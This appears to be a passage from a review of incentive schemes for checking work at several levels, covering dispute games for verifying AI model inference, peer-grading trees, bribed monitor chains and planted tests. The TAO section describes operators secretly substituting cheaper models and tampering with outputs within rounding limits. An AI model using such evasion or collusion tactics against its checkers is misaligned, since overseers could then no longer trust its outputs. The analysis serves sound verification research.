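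Lee's version picks a validator at random and asks for two numbers that combine to give the posted fingerprint. In his model, it is enough to test on fewer than 1% of occasions, with penalties under $1,000, to keep every validator attentive. The model assumes disputes always end correctly. The test also seems vulnerable to sharing, since a lazy validator might get the two numbers from a friend who did the work.

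### Checking neural networks

Companies increasingly run AI models on other people's computers, where the operator could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Proving every result with a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for verifiers, but *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take tens of minutes per answer for large language models. Truebit's procedure doesn't work directly, because it needs two honest computers to get exactly the same result. Graphics chips round numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

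TAO accepts small differences and narrows a dispute to one operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication. In tests on four models, this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once. The final ruling starts with a mathematical limit on rounding error. This limit is loose enough that deliberate tampering within it changed the output of the language model Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts. If the limit doesn't settle the dispute, a committee reruns the operation and votes, using much tighter limits measured on real chips. No attack succeeded against those tighter limits.

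Yao and colleagues give people a reason to check for errors by combining random audits, funded by user fees, with voluntary challenges, which pay the challenger only if they succeed. Suppose that running the full model costs 2 and that a dishonest operator saves 1 by running a smaller one. If audits and challenges together catch 5% of cheating and never convict an honest operator, a penalty above 20 is enough to deter cheating.

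Voluntary challenges are less reliable than they look. Yao and colleagues show that a challenge pays when the answer is wrong, but a challenger has to rerun the model to find out whether it is. If a successful challenger gets half of a penalty of 20 and the rerun costs 2, checking pays on average only when more than one answer in five is wrong. Volunteers therefore stop checking as cheating becomes rare. If only audits of 1% of answers remain, the penalty has to rise above 100 to deter cheating. The audits can be relied on because their funding doesn't depend on finding errors.

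Making checks cheaper also lowers the break-even rate. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* describes a method that spot-checks paths through a neural network and costs several orders of magnitude less than proving every step. None of the attacks its designers tried produced a forgery that passed.

Members of TAO's committee also have an incentive to skip the work, because they earn a fee when they rule that an answer is clean and can vote "clean" without running anything. Yao and colleagues assume that most members are honest.

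Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, instead let anyone challenge the judges' ruling, then the ruling on that challenge, and so on, with a deposit at stake each time. They require each deposit to exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the chance of an error, which is the break-even rule rearranged. If a challenge costs 1 and the error rate is one in 100,000, the deposit would have to exceed 100,000. Where errors seem too rare to attract challengers, Shi and Joo suggest paying some to investigate even when they expect no profit.

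## Peer grading in a tree, where each level checks the one below

Most of the blockchain designs rely on a judge who can settle any dispute. In a company or a university course, the few people at the top see very little of the work and depend on supervisors to check the rest. Economists have long disagreed about whether a hierarchy like this must lose control as it adds levels.

### Does control fade with depth?

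Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control must weaken as a firm adds layers. He defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If a is the same throughout a firm with n layers, the fraction that reaches the bottom is a^(n − 1).

Williamson based this partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length. In one, eighteen people in turn copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat. A firm is a similar relay, but it runs in both directions, with reports going up and instructions coming down. Williamson thought the losses would occur even if everyone wanted the same thing.

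These losses of control eventually make growth unprofitable. Suppose that each manager supervises five people, each layer loses 10% of control, and each rank earns 1.5 times as much as the rank below. A worker who did exactly what the owner wanted would bring in three times his wage. In a deep firm, total wages, including managers' pay, come to about 1.43 wages per production worker. With seven layers, 53% of the owner's intentions reach the bottom, so each worker brings in 1.59 wages and the firm makes money. With nine layers, only 43% reach the bottom, so each worker brings in 1.29 wages and the firm loses money. Under the version of Williamson's formula in Mookherjee (2009), *Incentives in Hierarchies*, profit peaks at seven layers.

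A hierarchy can be worth having even if some of the leader's wishes are lost at each level. *Long Review*, a review of Gordon Tullock's 1992 book *Economic Hierarchies*, describes his example of a dictator with 39 subjects arranged in three levels. Everyone performs ten acts a day, and each level loses 25% of the dictator's wishes. The 27 people at the bottom still do what he wants in about 114 of their 270 daily acts, compared with the ten he could perform alone.

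Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the loss depends on how the firm supervises people. They model effort instead of messages. A supervisor has limited time to divide among subordinates and sometimes finds out how much one of them worked. An employee caught working half the week gets half the pay, while one who isn't observed gets full pay. The more people an owner supervises, the less likely each is to be caught, so an owner who is the only supervisor can employ only a limited number of people.

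But the owner can also hire supervisors, and pay and monitor them the same way she would production workers. If the wage and the chance of being caught are the same at every layer, workers at every layer put in the same effort. When the firm turns a production worker into a supervisor, it loses what that worker produced and gains the profit of another small firm underneath. If that profit is larger than the lost output, the firm can keep adding layers forever.

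Having each level check the one below works only if the checks come as a surprise. Employees who know when someone is watching will work only during those hours, so getting an hour of work from each of 100 people takes 100 hours of watching. Someone must then watch the watchers for 100 hours, and so on up to the owner, who doesn't have 100 hours. With surprise checks, one hour of supervision can keep several people working.

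Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result. They write that it holds only with "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee presents the result as sound and lists later models in which it still holds, including one where the firm can judge supervisors only by their workers' output. He is less convinced by a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian that restores Williamson's limit. In that model, any slacking by a supervisor directly reduces the firm's revenue, as well as affecting the people supervised, and Mookherjee finds no explanation for this direct effect.

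The two sides are at least partly talking about different losses. A surprise inspection can make a manager try harder, but it can't recover a detail that somebody left out of a report. So Calvo and Wellisz's argument gives some reason to think a deep chain of checkers can work, provided that each level tests the level below instead of repeating its reports.

### Students who gave everyone top marks

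Peer grading, in which students mark each other's homework, is a good place to try checking in levels, because a large online course may have thousands of students and one instructor. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, describe a class of 83 students that used their website, CrowdGrader. Each student marked five submissions per assignment and earned a review grade for agreeing with the other markers.

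The early assignments were easy, and many submissions deserved full marks. As the course went on, students found that they could give full marks without reading anything. By the 13th assignment, 60% of them gave the maximum to every submission they reviewed. Because these students agreed with one another perfectly, they got excellent review grades, while the students who still read the work got poor ones. The instructor announced a new procedure to penalize this, and the share of students giving only full marks dropped sharply on the next assignment. But the hurriedly designed procedure didn't work, and the students went back to inflating grades.

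*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) finds the same weakness in several other peer-grading systems. Asking students to rate each other's reviews doesn't fix it, since everyone can be generous in those ratings too. Letting students appeal gives markers another reason to avoid low grades.

The instructor could regrade some submissions and penalize students whose marks are far off. In an example from the 2015 paper, a review takes five minutes and the review grade counts for a quarter of the total. For the penalty to work, each student needs at least a 50% chance that the instructor will regrade a submission they reviewed. In a class of 100, the instructor has to grade 13 submissions, which is manageable because each one tests several students. In a class of 10,000, the instructor would have to grade about 1,300.

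Part of that work comes from a design choice. In the 2015 scheme, students whom the instructor doesn't check are still compared with their peers. Suppose everyone gives a submission the mark D when it deserves q, and the instructor checks with probability p. A student who reads the work and marks it more honestly can gain at most

α × p² × (D − q)²

where α is the weight on accuracy. With no peer comparison the gain would be α × p × (D − q)², which is larger because p is less than one. In the example, dropping the comparison would cut the required chance from 50% to 25%, and the instructor's load from 13 submissions to six.

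De Alfaro and colleagues keep peer comparison because it spreads the instructor's influence to students who aren't checked directly. This works once most students grade honestly, because a lazy grader then disagrees with most of the others. But it fails in a class where students have already settled on giving top marks, which is the class that needs help, so Zarkoob and colleagues leave peer comparison off by default.

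Instructor checks seemed to help in real classes. In CrowdGrader classes of at least 50 students in the first half of 2015, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they graded, across 93 assignments without the checks. Across 31 assignments where instructors and teaching assistants also graded, 11.3% did. The 2015 paper concludes that unjustified top marks "effectively ceased", which seems too strong. When instructors reviewed the work that still got top marks, they graded 73.3% of it within 10% of the maximum, so about a quarter of those marks were still clearly too high. Instructors chose whether to use the checks, and those who did may have run stricter classes anyway.

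### Building the tree

Direct checks don't scale, so the 2015 paper also proposed a tree. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) gave a fuller theory that covers crowd workers as well as students.

Each worker at the lowest level of the tree gets k tasks. Each worker at the next level is responsible for k of these workers and does one randomly chosen task from each. This pattern repeats up to a single supervisor at the top, who does one task from each of k direct subordinates. A worker receives a penalty C if their answer to the shared task differs from their superior's.

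Students don't know which of their tasks is the shared one, and they don't read each other's reviews. A student near the top of the tree marks five pieces of homework, just like a student at the bottom, and a computer compares the marks. This avoids one source of trouble seen in Gujarat, where an auditor had to decide whether to report a violation.

If each person does five tasks and there are seven levels of workers, the tree holds 97,655 workers, and the supervisor at the top still does only five tasks. But the 19,530 workers above the lowest level, a fifth of the total, spend their time repeating tasks that someone else has done. This is less wasteful when the organizer wants second opinions anyway.

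### The penalty that keeps every level careful

A superior who is also a student may be wrong. If mistakes at one level make the next level careless, the tree could fail as Williamson expected. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a large enough penalty prevents this.

Let e be a worker's probability of getting a task wrong, and let f(e) be the effort each task takes at that error rate. Effort falls as e rises, because sloppy work is easier, and the curve gets steeper near zero, because the last few errors are the hardest to remove. The slope f'(e) is therefore negative, and −f'(e) measures the extra effort a small further improvement takes. Let ε be the error rate the organizer will tolerate, which must be below one half.

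When the supervisor checks people directly, with probability p, a worker's total cost is

k·f(e) + p·C·e

The worker keeps improving until the extra effort equals the saving in penalties. Errors stay below ε if

p > k·(−f'(ε)) / C

This required probability doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, so the number of checks grows in proportion to it.

In the tree, everyone is checked once, but by a superior who errs with probability w. The worker's cost becomes

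k·f(e) + C·e(1 − w) + C·(1 − e)w + D·e·w

The second term covers cases where the worker is wrong and the superior is right. The third covers cases where the worker is right but is penalized because the superior is wrong. The last term covers cases where both are wrong, and D is the average penalty in those cases. D is zero if they always give the same wrong answer, and C if they always give different wrong answers.

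Now consider a worker who thinks about being slightly more careful. When the superior is right, which happens with probability 1 − w, a better answer avoids the penalty. When the superior is wrong, a better answer may cause one. The net saving per unit of improvement is at least C(1 − 2w). If the superior's error is below ε, this is more than C(1 − 2ε). So suppose the organizer sets

C ≥ k·(−f'(ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

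For a worker whose error rate is ε or higher, the reduction in penalties from improving then outweighs the extra effort, so the worker improves until their error rate is below ε.

The rest follows by induction. The supervisor at the top has an error rate below ε by assumption, so the workers at the first level choose an error rate below ε. Those workers supervise the second level, so the workers there also choose an error rate below ε. The same reasoning applies at every level below, and the formula doesn't include the depth of the tree.

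The factor 1 − 2w also appears in the relay formula, where it compounds with every level. In the tree, only the immediate superior's factor affects a worker's incentive, because the superior does the shared task from scratch.

The tree also avoids the problem seen with the 83 students. A worker's penalty depends only on the people above, so being lazy isn't safe even when many peers are lazy too. Every stable arrangement in the model has all workers below ε, whereas rewarding agreement among peers also allows a stable arrangement in which nobody does any work.

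### An example on either side of the threshold

The following example uses invented numbers. Let each task have two possible answers, so two people who are both wrong agree and pay nothing (D = 0). Let the effort function be f(e) = −ln e, give each worker five tasks, and let the supervisor at the top be perfect. Setting the extra effort equal to the saving gives a worker's best error rate:

e = k / (C(1 − 2w))

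To keep errors below 10%, the formula for C requires a penalty of 5 × 10 / 0.8 = 62.5. The table also includes two smaller penalties for comparison.

| Level | C = 62.5 | C = 40 | C = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 19% | 24% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 6 | 10% | 21% | 38% |
| 7 | 10% | 22% | 62% |

With a penalty of 62.5, the error rate rises gradually to 10% and stays there, however many levels the organizer adds. By contrast, a relay that flipped the answer 8% of the time at each level would be wrong 35% of the time after seven levels.

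With a penalty of 35, each level makes slightly more errors than the one above, which weakens the incentive for the level below to be careful, until checking stops working. The calculated error rate at level 7 is 62%, but guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong only half the time, so people at that level would presumably just guess. Nobody below them then has a reason to make an effort, because careful and careless work are equally likely to match a superior's guess.

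The boundary between the two outcomes is at 40. Errors stop rising only at a rate where a worker is exactly as accurate as the superior, which means

e(1 − 2e) = k / C

The left side peaks at 1/8, when e is 25%, so the equation has a solution only if C is at least 8k, or 40 in this example. If C is between 40 and 62.5, the errors settle above the target. If C is below 40, they never settle. De Alfaro and colleagues use the same effort function to prove that their bound on C can't be lowered in general.

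This could easily mislead an organizer who tries the scheme on a small scale first. In a one-level tree, penalties of 40 and 35 give similar error rates, 12.5% and 14%, and the difference becomes obvious only several levels down.

In this example, the tree also saves the supervisor a lot of work. With the same penalty of 62.5 and the same 10% target, direct checking would require p to be above 80%. The supervisor would then have to check more than 78,000 of the 97,655 workers, compared with five in the tree.

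Workers bear some of the burden. When worker and superior are each wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 18% of shared tasks, and in half of those cases the worker was right. The average penalty is 11.3, about as much as the 11.5 units of effort that the five tasks take. Stricter targets need much larger penalties, about 111 for a 5% error rate and 510 for 1%. The theorem assumes that people stay despite these penalties. Calvo and Wellisz's model includes a wage high enough to keep people from quitting, and a real crowdsourcing company would need one too.

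### Why workers must know their level

The induction starts from the first level, where workers know that a reliable supervisor is checking them. The argument fails if workers know that a tree exists but not where they are in it.

Suppose that 1,000 workers have five tasks each and that everyone gives the same fixed answer to everything. Each worker has only a 0.5% chance of being one of the five whom the supervisor checks. Otherwise, the worker's superior is another worker giving the fixed answer, and an honest answer that differs from it incurs a penalty of C. Giving the fixed answer therefore carries a smaller expected penalty and takes less effort. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are more than twice as many workers as tasks per worker.

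Telling people their level breaks up the arrangement from the top. The five workers at level 1 know that the supervisor checks them, so they do the work. The 25 at level 2 can figure this out, so they do the work too. A three-bit message is enough to name one of seven levels. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that a much shorter message wouldn't work in a large tree. If several levels share a label, most of the people with that label are near the bottom, and almost all of their superiors have the same label, so they again don't know whether anyone above them is honest.

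Workers don't need to know who their superior is, and it is better if they don't, because people who know each other's names can make side deals. But a student at level 7 does have to believe that level 6 is careful, which depends on level 6 believing the same about level 5, and so on up the tree. That seems like a lot to ask of a tired student. An organizer could perhaps help by publishing how often the upper levels agreed with the supervisor.

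### Unequal ability, and grades instead of yes or no

Real workers differ in skill. De Alfaro and colleagues call a worker proficient if the penalty is large enough to keep that worker's error below ε under a superior who meets the target. They show that all proficient workers stay below ε as long as the population is proficient on average. Only the average matters because a worker doesn't know which superior they have. A worker whose superior is equally likely to err 5% or 15% of the time has the same incentive as one whose superior errs 10% of the time. The theorem doesn't bound the error of workers who aren't proficient.

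For numerical grades, the penalty is a constant times the squared difference between the two marks. A superior's random errors then don't weaken the incentive to be careful, because they raise the average penalty by the same amount whether the worker is careful or not.

A superior who consistently leans one way is more harmful. If superiors tend to mark two points too high, their subordinates lose least by doing the same. The theorem therefore assumes that workers' biases average out to zero. That assumption may well be wrong in a class where everybody grades their classmates a little too kindly.

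### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The tasks must have answers that a second person can find independently. Workers must also make their mistakes independently, because the comparison can't detect an error that worker and superior both make, and AI reviewers built on similar models often share blind spots. The model also excludes side deals, but a worker and a superior who found each other could agree on their answers.

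Students who grade the same submission might find each other more easily than the theory allows. De Alfaro and colleagues argue against planting tasks with known answers, a common practice in crowdsourcing that they say has improved workers' performance, because students could compare notes and spot the planted ones. They could ask, for instance, who else got "the Android app where the ball goes through the green wall". The same trick could work in the basic tree. Most tasks there go to only one person, so two students who discover that they have the same submission have probably found the one that the computer will compare. Giving every task to several people, which De Alfaro and colleagues also consider, would hide the shared submission better.

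The target is also an overall error rate, so a checker can meet it while missing faulty work. If 2% of submissions are faulty, a checker who passes everything has a 2% error rate, well within a 10% target. The theorem guarantees something about misses only when the tolerated error is well below the share of faulty work, and that requires a larger penalty.

The 2015 paper found a version of this problem in grading. When most submissions are about equally good, students can guess the right mark, so by the paper's calculations they have little reason to read the work. Suppose that the average true grade is 9.5 out of 10, a review takes 20 minutes, and each superior has five subordinates. The tree then discourages automatic top marks only if the true grades have a standard deviation of at least one point. De Alfaro and colleagues report that, in practice, students made less effort when the grades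 were easy to guess.

The penalty also has to be enforceable. An instructor can deduct only so many marks, and the 2015 paper warns that weighting accuracy too heavily leads to "unhappy students". An anonymous crowd worker can leave without paying a fine larger than the pay they are owed.

The classroom results come from instructors checking students directly. Neither paper reports a trial of the tree, so it is unknown whether people several levels down would behave as the theorem predicts.

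### Checking proven graders less often

Some courses have reduced the instructor's work more simply by spending less time on students who have shown they can grade. Mechanical TA, which Zarkoob and colleagues describe, starts every student in a supervised pool, where teaching assistants regrade everything and only the assistants' grades count.

Students can also practice on old submissions with known grades. A practice review starts with ten points and loses the square of each error, so a student who is off by two on one question loses four points, while one who is off by one on two questions loses two. By default, a student who scores at least 35 out of 50 over five reviews moves to an independent pool, where assistants look at the student's grading only for a random spot check, an appeal or a complaint.

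An early version ran for several years in a computer science course called Computers and Society. According to Zarkoob and colleagues, a 2015 study of the course found that the system greatly reduced the assistants' work and helped students grade more accurately. The course used practice reviews, spot checks and separate pools together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

Assistants can also choose what to check according to the grade a student gives. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) prove that this takes less of the assistants' time than checking every grade with the same probability. If lazy students mostly give top marks, for example, assistants can check those marks more often. But assistants still check the students directly, so a class ten times as large would presumably need about ten times as many checks.

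## Monitors who can be bribed by those they monitor

The peer-grading tree keeps every level careful only if nobody makes side deals. But when a checker finds a fault, the person responsible may offer a bribe to keep it quiet. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives, where he asked who would guard the guards.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with Plato, whose character Glaucon thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, in an endless chain.

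Hurwicz thinks that real societies often escape this problem. Some people are simply honest, and he calls them "intervenors" when they also have the power to discipline others. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption below them. He also suggests arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 protects a treasure and answers to guard 2, who answers to guard 3, who answers to guard 1. This gives all three guards a monitor without requiring an infinite chain.

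Hurwicz says the circle works if watching makes people truthful. That assumes the hard part is already solved, since three guards who get along could split the treasure. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that monitors in a circle have indirect power over their own monitors. Guard 1 can threaten guard 3, who can threaten guard 2, who is supposed to report guard 1.

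Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which helped their careers. So self-interest can sometimes break up a corrupt chain, though it must have helped that these officials weren't getting a share of the bribes.

### Matching the bribe

The economist Jean Tirole gave the classic analysis of bribed supervisors in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has three tiers: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sometimes learns something about the agent that the principal can't see. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

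Suppose a city needs a road that costs the contractor either $80,000 or $100,000 to build, with equal probability. Only the contractor knows which. The city needs the road in either case, so it pays $100,000, and a contractor with low costs keeps $20,000. The city therefore hires an inspector, who finds proof of low costs in half of the $80,000 jobs. When an honest inspector finds proof, the city pays only $80,000.

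But a contractor facing that proof would pay the inspector up to $20,000 to hide it. To keep the inspector honest, the city has to offer at least $20,000 for the proof, which is the full amount it hoped to save.

The inspector can still be useful. Proof turns up on a quarter of all jobs, so the rewards average $5,000 a job, and the city can recover some of that by cutting the inspector's salary. In Tirole's model it can't recover the full amount, because the supervisor dislikes unpredictable income and wants compensation for it. Bribes may also be worth less to the inspector than they cost the contractor. If the contractor can offer only awkward favors that the inspector values at $12,000, a reward of $12,000 is enough.

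Tirole's principal is trustworthy and stands directly above the supervisor. In a longer chain, the person paying for evidence may also be corrupt. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that an officer bargaining over a bribe has to consider that someone may catch him taking it. He would then be bargaining over another bribe, this time as the one paying.

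### A chain in which anyone can take a bribe

Strulovici's model extends this bargain to an endless chain of monitors. It begins with a person who may commit a crime. Monitor 1 can investigate at a cost c, and if the person is guilty, the investigation finds proof with probability d. Monitor 1 then either accuses the person or announces that he found nothing, which ends the matter.

An accusation brings in monitor 2, who can investigate whether monitor 1 really had proof. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of making it up, monitor 3 can investigate monitor 2, and so on. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, these monitors can make false accusations. (An accusation without proof counts as false even if the accused happens to be guilty.)

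Monitor n cares only about money. He earns a reward Rₙ for an accusation and pays a penalty Pₙ if the next monitor accuses him. He can also take a bribe to stay silent when he finds real proof against the monitor below.

Suppose monitor 2 can prove that monitor 1 made a false accusation. Exposure would cost monitor 1 $300 and earn monitor 2 $200. Any bribe between $200 and $300 leaves both of them better off, so monitor 2 buries the proof. To prevent this, the reward for exposing someone has to be at least as large as that person's penalty. It actually has to be a little larger, because making an accusation is risky even when it is true. If the next monitor accuses people regardless of the facts with probability b, the condition is

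Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + b·Pₙ

If the rewards are too small to meet this condition, monitors take bribes to hide every true discovery, and the only accusations they make are false. Strulovici therefore studies "collusion-free equilibria", stable arrangements in which the condition holds and nobody takes bribes.

### The monitor's four options

High rewards create a different problem, because a monitor can collect them without finding anything. Each monitor has four strategies. Here g is the chance that the monitor below made a false accusation, and h is the chance that the monitor above will investigate honestly. The last two columns use invented numbers: a reward of 100, a checking cost of 10, d = 0.5, g = 0.4, h = 0.6 and b = 0.1.

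| Strategy | Average payoff | If the penalty is 150 | If the penalty is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and report honestly | d·g·(R − b·P) − c | 7 | 4 |
| Accuse without investigating | R − (d·h + b)·P | 40 | −20 |
| Investigate, then accuse whatever the result | Honest payoff + (1 − d·g) × payoff from accusing blindly | 39 | −12 |
| Close the case without investigating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 150, a monitor does best by accusing without investigating. A false accuser pays the penalty only 40% of the time, which costs 60 on average, while the reward is 100. Raising the penalty to 300 makes honest investigation the best choice.

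But the next monitor up can now take a bribe of as much as 300 to stay silent, so the reward for exposing a false accuser has to be at least 300, which is three times the reward one level down. A reward that large again makes it tempting to accuse blindly, so the penalty for doing so has to be larger still.

### Why rewards must keep growing

Honest investigation requires that blind accusation doesn't pay, so

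Rₙ ≤ (d·h + b)·Pₙ

The bribery condition also says that the next reward, Rₙ₊₁, is at least Pₙ. Putting these together gives

Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Rₙ / (d·h + b)

The probabilities h and b add up to at most 1, so if investigations sometimes fail (d < 1) and the next monitor sometimes investigates honestly (h > 0), d·h + b is less than 1. Each reward then has to be larger than the one before.

Could the growth become so slow that the rewards never pass some ceiling? It could if h shrank toward zero. But if the next monitor hardly ever investigates honestly, a false accuser runs little extra risk compared with an honest one, so nobody would pay for an investigation. Strulovici shows that h has to be at least c divided by the penalty, and therefore at least c divided by the largest reward. Each reward must then exceed the previous one by a factor of at least

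1 / (1 − (1 − d) × c / largest reward)

For example, suppose an investigation finds existing proof half the time and costs a tenth of the largest possible reward. The factor is 1 / 0.95, so rewards grow by about 5% per level and double every 13 or 14 levels. Even if they start as low as the cost of one investigation, they pass that limit within about 45 levels.

The resulting theorem is that if investigations are imperfect and rewards have an upper limit, no monitor ever investigates and reports truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium. The failure spreads down through every level because a monitor who doesn't expect an honest check from above has no reason to be honest. Becker and Stigler relied on the threat of losing a good job to keep enforcers honest. That loss counts as a penalty here, but the value of the job limits it.

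The 5% is a floor, and the two conditions together require much faster growth. The reward has to be at least Pₙ₋₁ + b·Pₙ to prevent bribes, and at most (d·h + b)·Pₙ to prevent blind accusations. Both can hold only if

Pₙ₋₁ ≤ d·h·Pₙ

Since h can't exceed 1, each penalty must be at least 1/d times the one below it. If investigations succeed half the time, penalties must at least double at every level. A $1,000 fine for the original offender then requires a penalty of more than $1 million for monitor 10, and the reward for exposing monitor 10 must be at least as large.

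### Shorter chains and checks on clean reports

No real organization has 45 levels of inspectors, and a short chain in which everyone is corruptible fails simply because nobody checks the last monitor. The calculation is more useful for a chain that ends with someone honest. If monitor 6 is honest and investigations succeed half the time, monitor 5 needs a penalty of at least $32,000 to support a $1,000 fine at the bottom. If investigations succeed 90% of the time, the minimum falls to about $1,700. Better detection and fewer levels can therefore make the penalties affordable, as long as the person at the top is honest.

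The basic model also makes bribery unusually safe, because a monitor who hides evidence reports finding nothing and the case closes without anyone checking him. Most sensible auditing systems check some clean reports too, as the back-checks in Gujarat did.

Strulovici sketches a version in which the next monitor also investigates people who report nothing. A monitor who takes a bribe then risks a penalty, so the reward for honesty no longer has to match the whole bribe. The impossibility result holds only if the chance of catching a false accuser and the chance of catching someone who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 1. If each is 40%, at least one of the two penalties at every level has to be at least 25% larger than the penalty at the level below. If each is 50% or more, penalties no longer have to grow under this argument. This matters in practice because an inspector who repeats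 a measurement may well catch more than half of the invented ones.

Strulovici also assumes that a monitor and the person he caught always reach a deal if one would benefit both. He cites New York City's Knapp and Mollen commissions, which found collusion among police. But bargaining over a crime is difficult, and an employer can make it harder. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies what happens when the employer varies monitors' incentives at random, so that a criminal doesn't know how large a bribe to offer.

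For example, suppose a conviction would cost a criminal 15. If every monitor would lose 10 on average by accepting a bribe, the criminal offers slightly more than 10 and goes free. Now suppose the employer secretly gives 40% of monitors so little to lose that they would accept a token bribe, and leaves the other 60% as before. A token offer works 40% of the time and saves the criminal 6 on average, whereas an offer of slightly more than 10 always works but saves just under 5. The criminal therefore makes the token offer, and 60% of cases end in a conviction. The monitors' average stake falls from 10 to 6, which should reduce the employer's wage costs, while the criminal's expected cost falls only from 10 to 9. Ortner and Chassang find that randomizing monitors' stakes doesn't always help, because the result depends on what the criminal and the monitor already know about each other.

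### Testing the monitor with a planned offense

The principal can avoid relying on another monitor if she already knows the right answer. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract based on this idea. A 2010 draft gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills and is too busy to check his work. If she paid him extra for finding a mismatch, he would always report one, and if she paid him the same whatever he said, he wouldn't count.

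Ann solves this by sometimes taking some money from the till herself. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and a match on other nights. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Rahman's formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. With probability m, the principal tells Friday to work, and otherwise tells him to shirk. Robinson doesn't know which. He earns 1/m for reporting "worked" if Friday was told to work, and 1/(1 − m) for reporting "shirked" if Friday was told to shirk. Any other report earns him nothing.

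With m = 0.95, the two payments are about 1.05 and 20. Always guessing "worked" earns an average of about 1 (0.95 × 1.05), as does always guessing "shirked" (0.05 × 20). Looking earns an average of 2. If looking costs 1, Robinson is indifferent between looking and guessing, and slightly larger payments would make him prefer to look. The principal also loses Friday's work 5% of the time. She can make the planned shirking rarer, but at 1% the payment for catching it rises to 100.

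Truebit's planted errors work the same way, as do many ordinary tests. Rahman cites undercover inspectors who smuggle weapons past airport screeners, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. In these tests, the principal knows the truth because she created the offense. Strulovici's monitors, by contrast, learn everything they know about a case from someone who might be lying.

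The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson about the instruction. If Friday is told to work, he can stay idle and ask Robinson to report "worked", and both get paid for doing nothing. Rahman acknowledges this weakness and gives a version of the payments that removes Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but nothing in the two-person model stops Robinson from buying the information. He suggests that adding a second worker would make a collusion-resistant contract possible.

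Strulovici points out that the principal might also be corrupt and warn someone about a test. And some offenses are too harmful to stage. A police chief can drop a wallet as a test, but can't commit a murder to see whether detectives solve it.

### What a second overseer adds

Elected governments also have long chains of supervision. The people at the top usually don't know how hard an official worked, but they eventually see whether a policy succeeded. In the working paper *Oversight and Hierarchies*, Landa and Le Bihan (2015) ask whether seeing the outcome is enough to make overseers investigate. In their model, each superior can only keep or fire the person below.

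Suppose hard work by an official succeeds 80% of the time in good years and 40% in bad years, while slack work succeeds 40% of the time in good years and 20% in bad years. One overseer can pay to learn how hard the official worked and what kind of year it was. Before the result is known, he has to decide whether to fire the official.

The voters have to give this overseer a reason to investigate. In this example, they do so by keeping him if he retained an official who then succeeded, or fired one who then failed. This rewards him for predicting the result rather than for rewarding effort. If the overseer finds that the official worked hard in a bad year, failure is still more likely than success, so the overseer has a 60% chance of keeping his own job if he fires the official and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The official expects this and doesn't work hard in bad years. Landa and Le Bihan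 prove that with a single overseer, no wage is high enough to produce hard work in both kinds of year.

Adding a second overseer can solve the problem. Voters now judge him by whether his decision about the first overseer matches the result, and they ignore what happened to the official. He therefore has no reason to care whether the first overseer kept the official. This leaves the first overseer free to reward hard work even in a bad year, so his promise to do so becomes credible.

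The first overseer still has a reason to investigate. The second overseer keeps the first only after confirming that the official worked hard in a good year, which is easier if the first has already learned the facts. More overseers can strengthen the incentives further, but only while the highest one is uncertain enough about the result to investigate. If overseers see the result before they decide, none of them investigates, because they can match their decisions to it without doing so.

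The model relies on the voters learning the result, which is outside evidence that Strulovici's chain lacks. It also assumes there are no side payments, and would be very vulnerable to them. The first overseer can credibly reward hard work only because he neither gains nor loses by firing the official, so a lazy official could keep his job with a very small bribe.

### When the evidence runs out

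Even a chain without bribes can fail if checking uses up the evidence. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, gives the example of an athlete's two blood samples. One laboratory tests sample A, and another later tests sample B. No blood is left for anyone to check the second laboratory's result, so it can report whatever suits it. Its report then doesn't show whether the first laboratory was honest, and the first has no reason to be honest either.

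Even a thousand samples wouldn't help. Each laboratory will test properly only if it expects an informative test after its own. The last laboratory can't expect one, so its test would be worthless, which removes the incentive for the laboratory before it, and so on back to the first. Strulovici calls this a paradox because nobody performs even the first test, so the samples never actually run out. He proves that no system of rewards can fix this when the number of samples has a fixed limit and the laboratories don't care about the truth.

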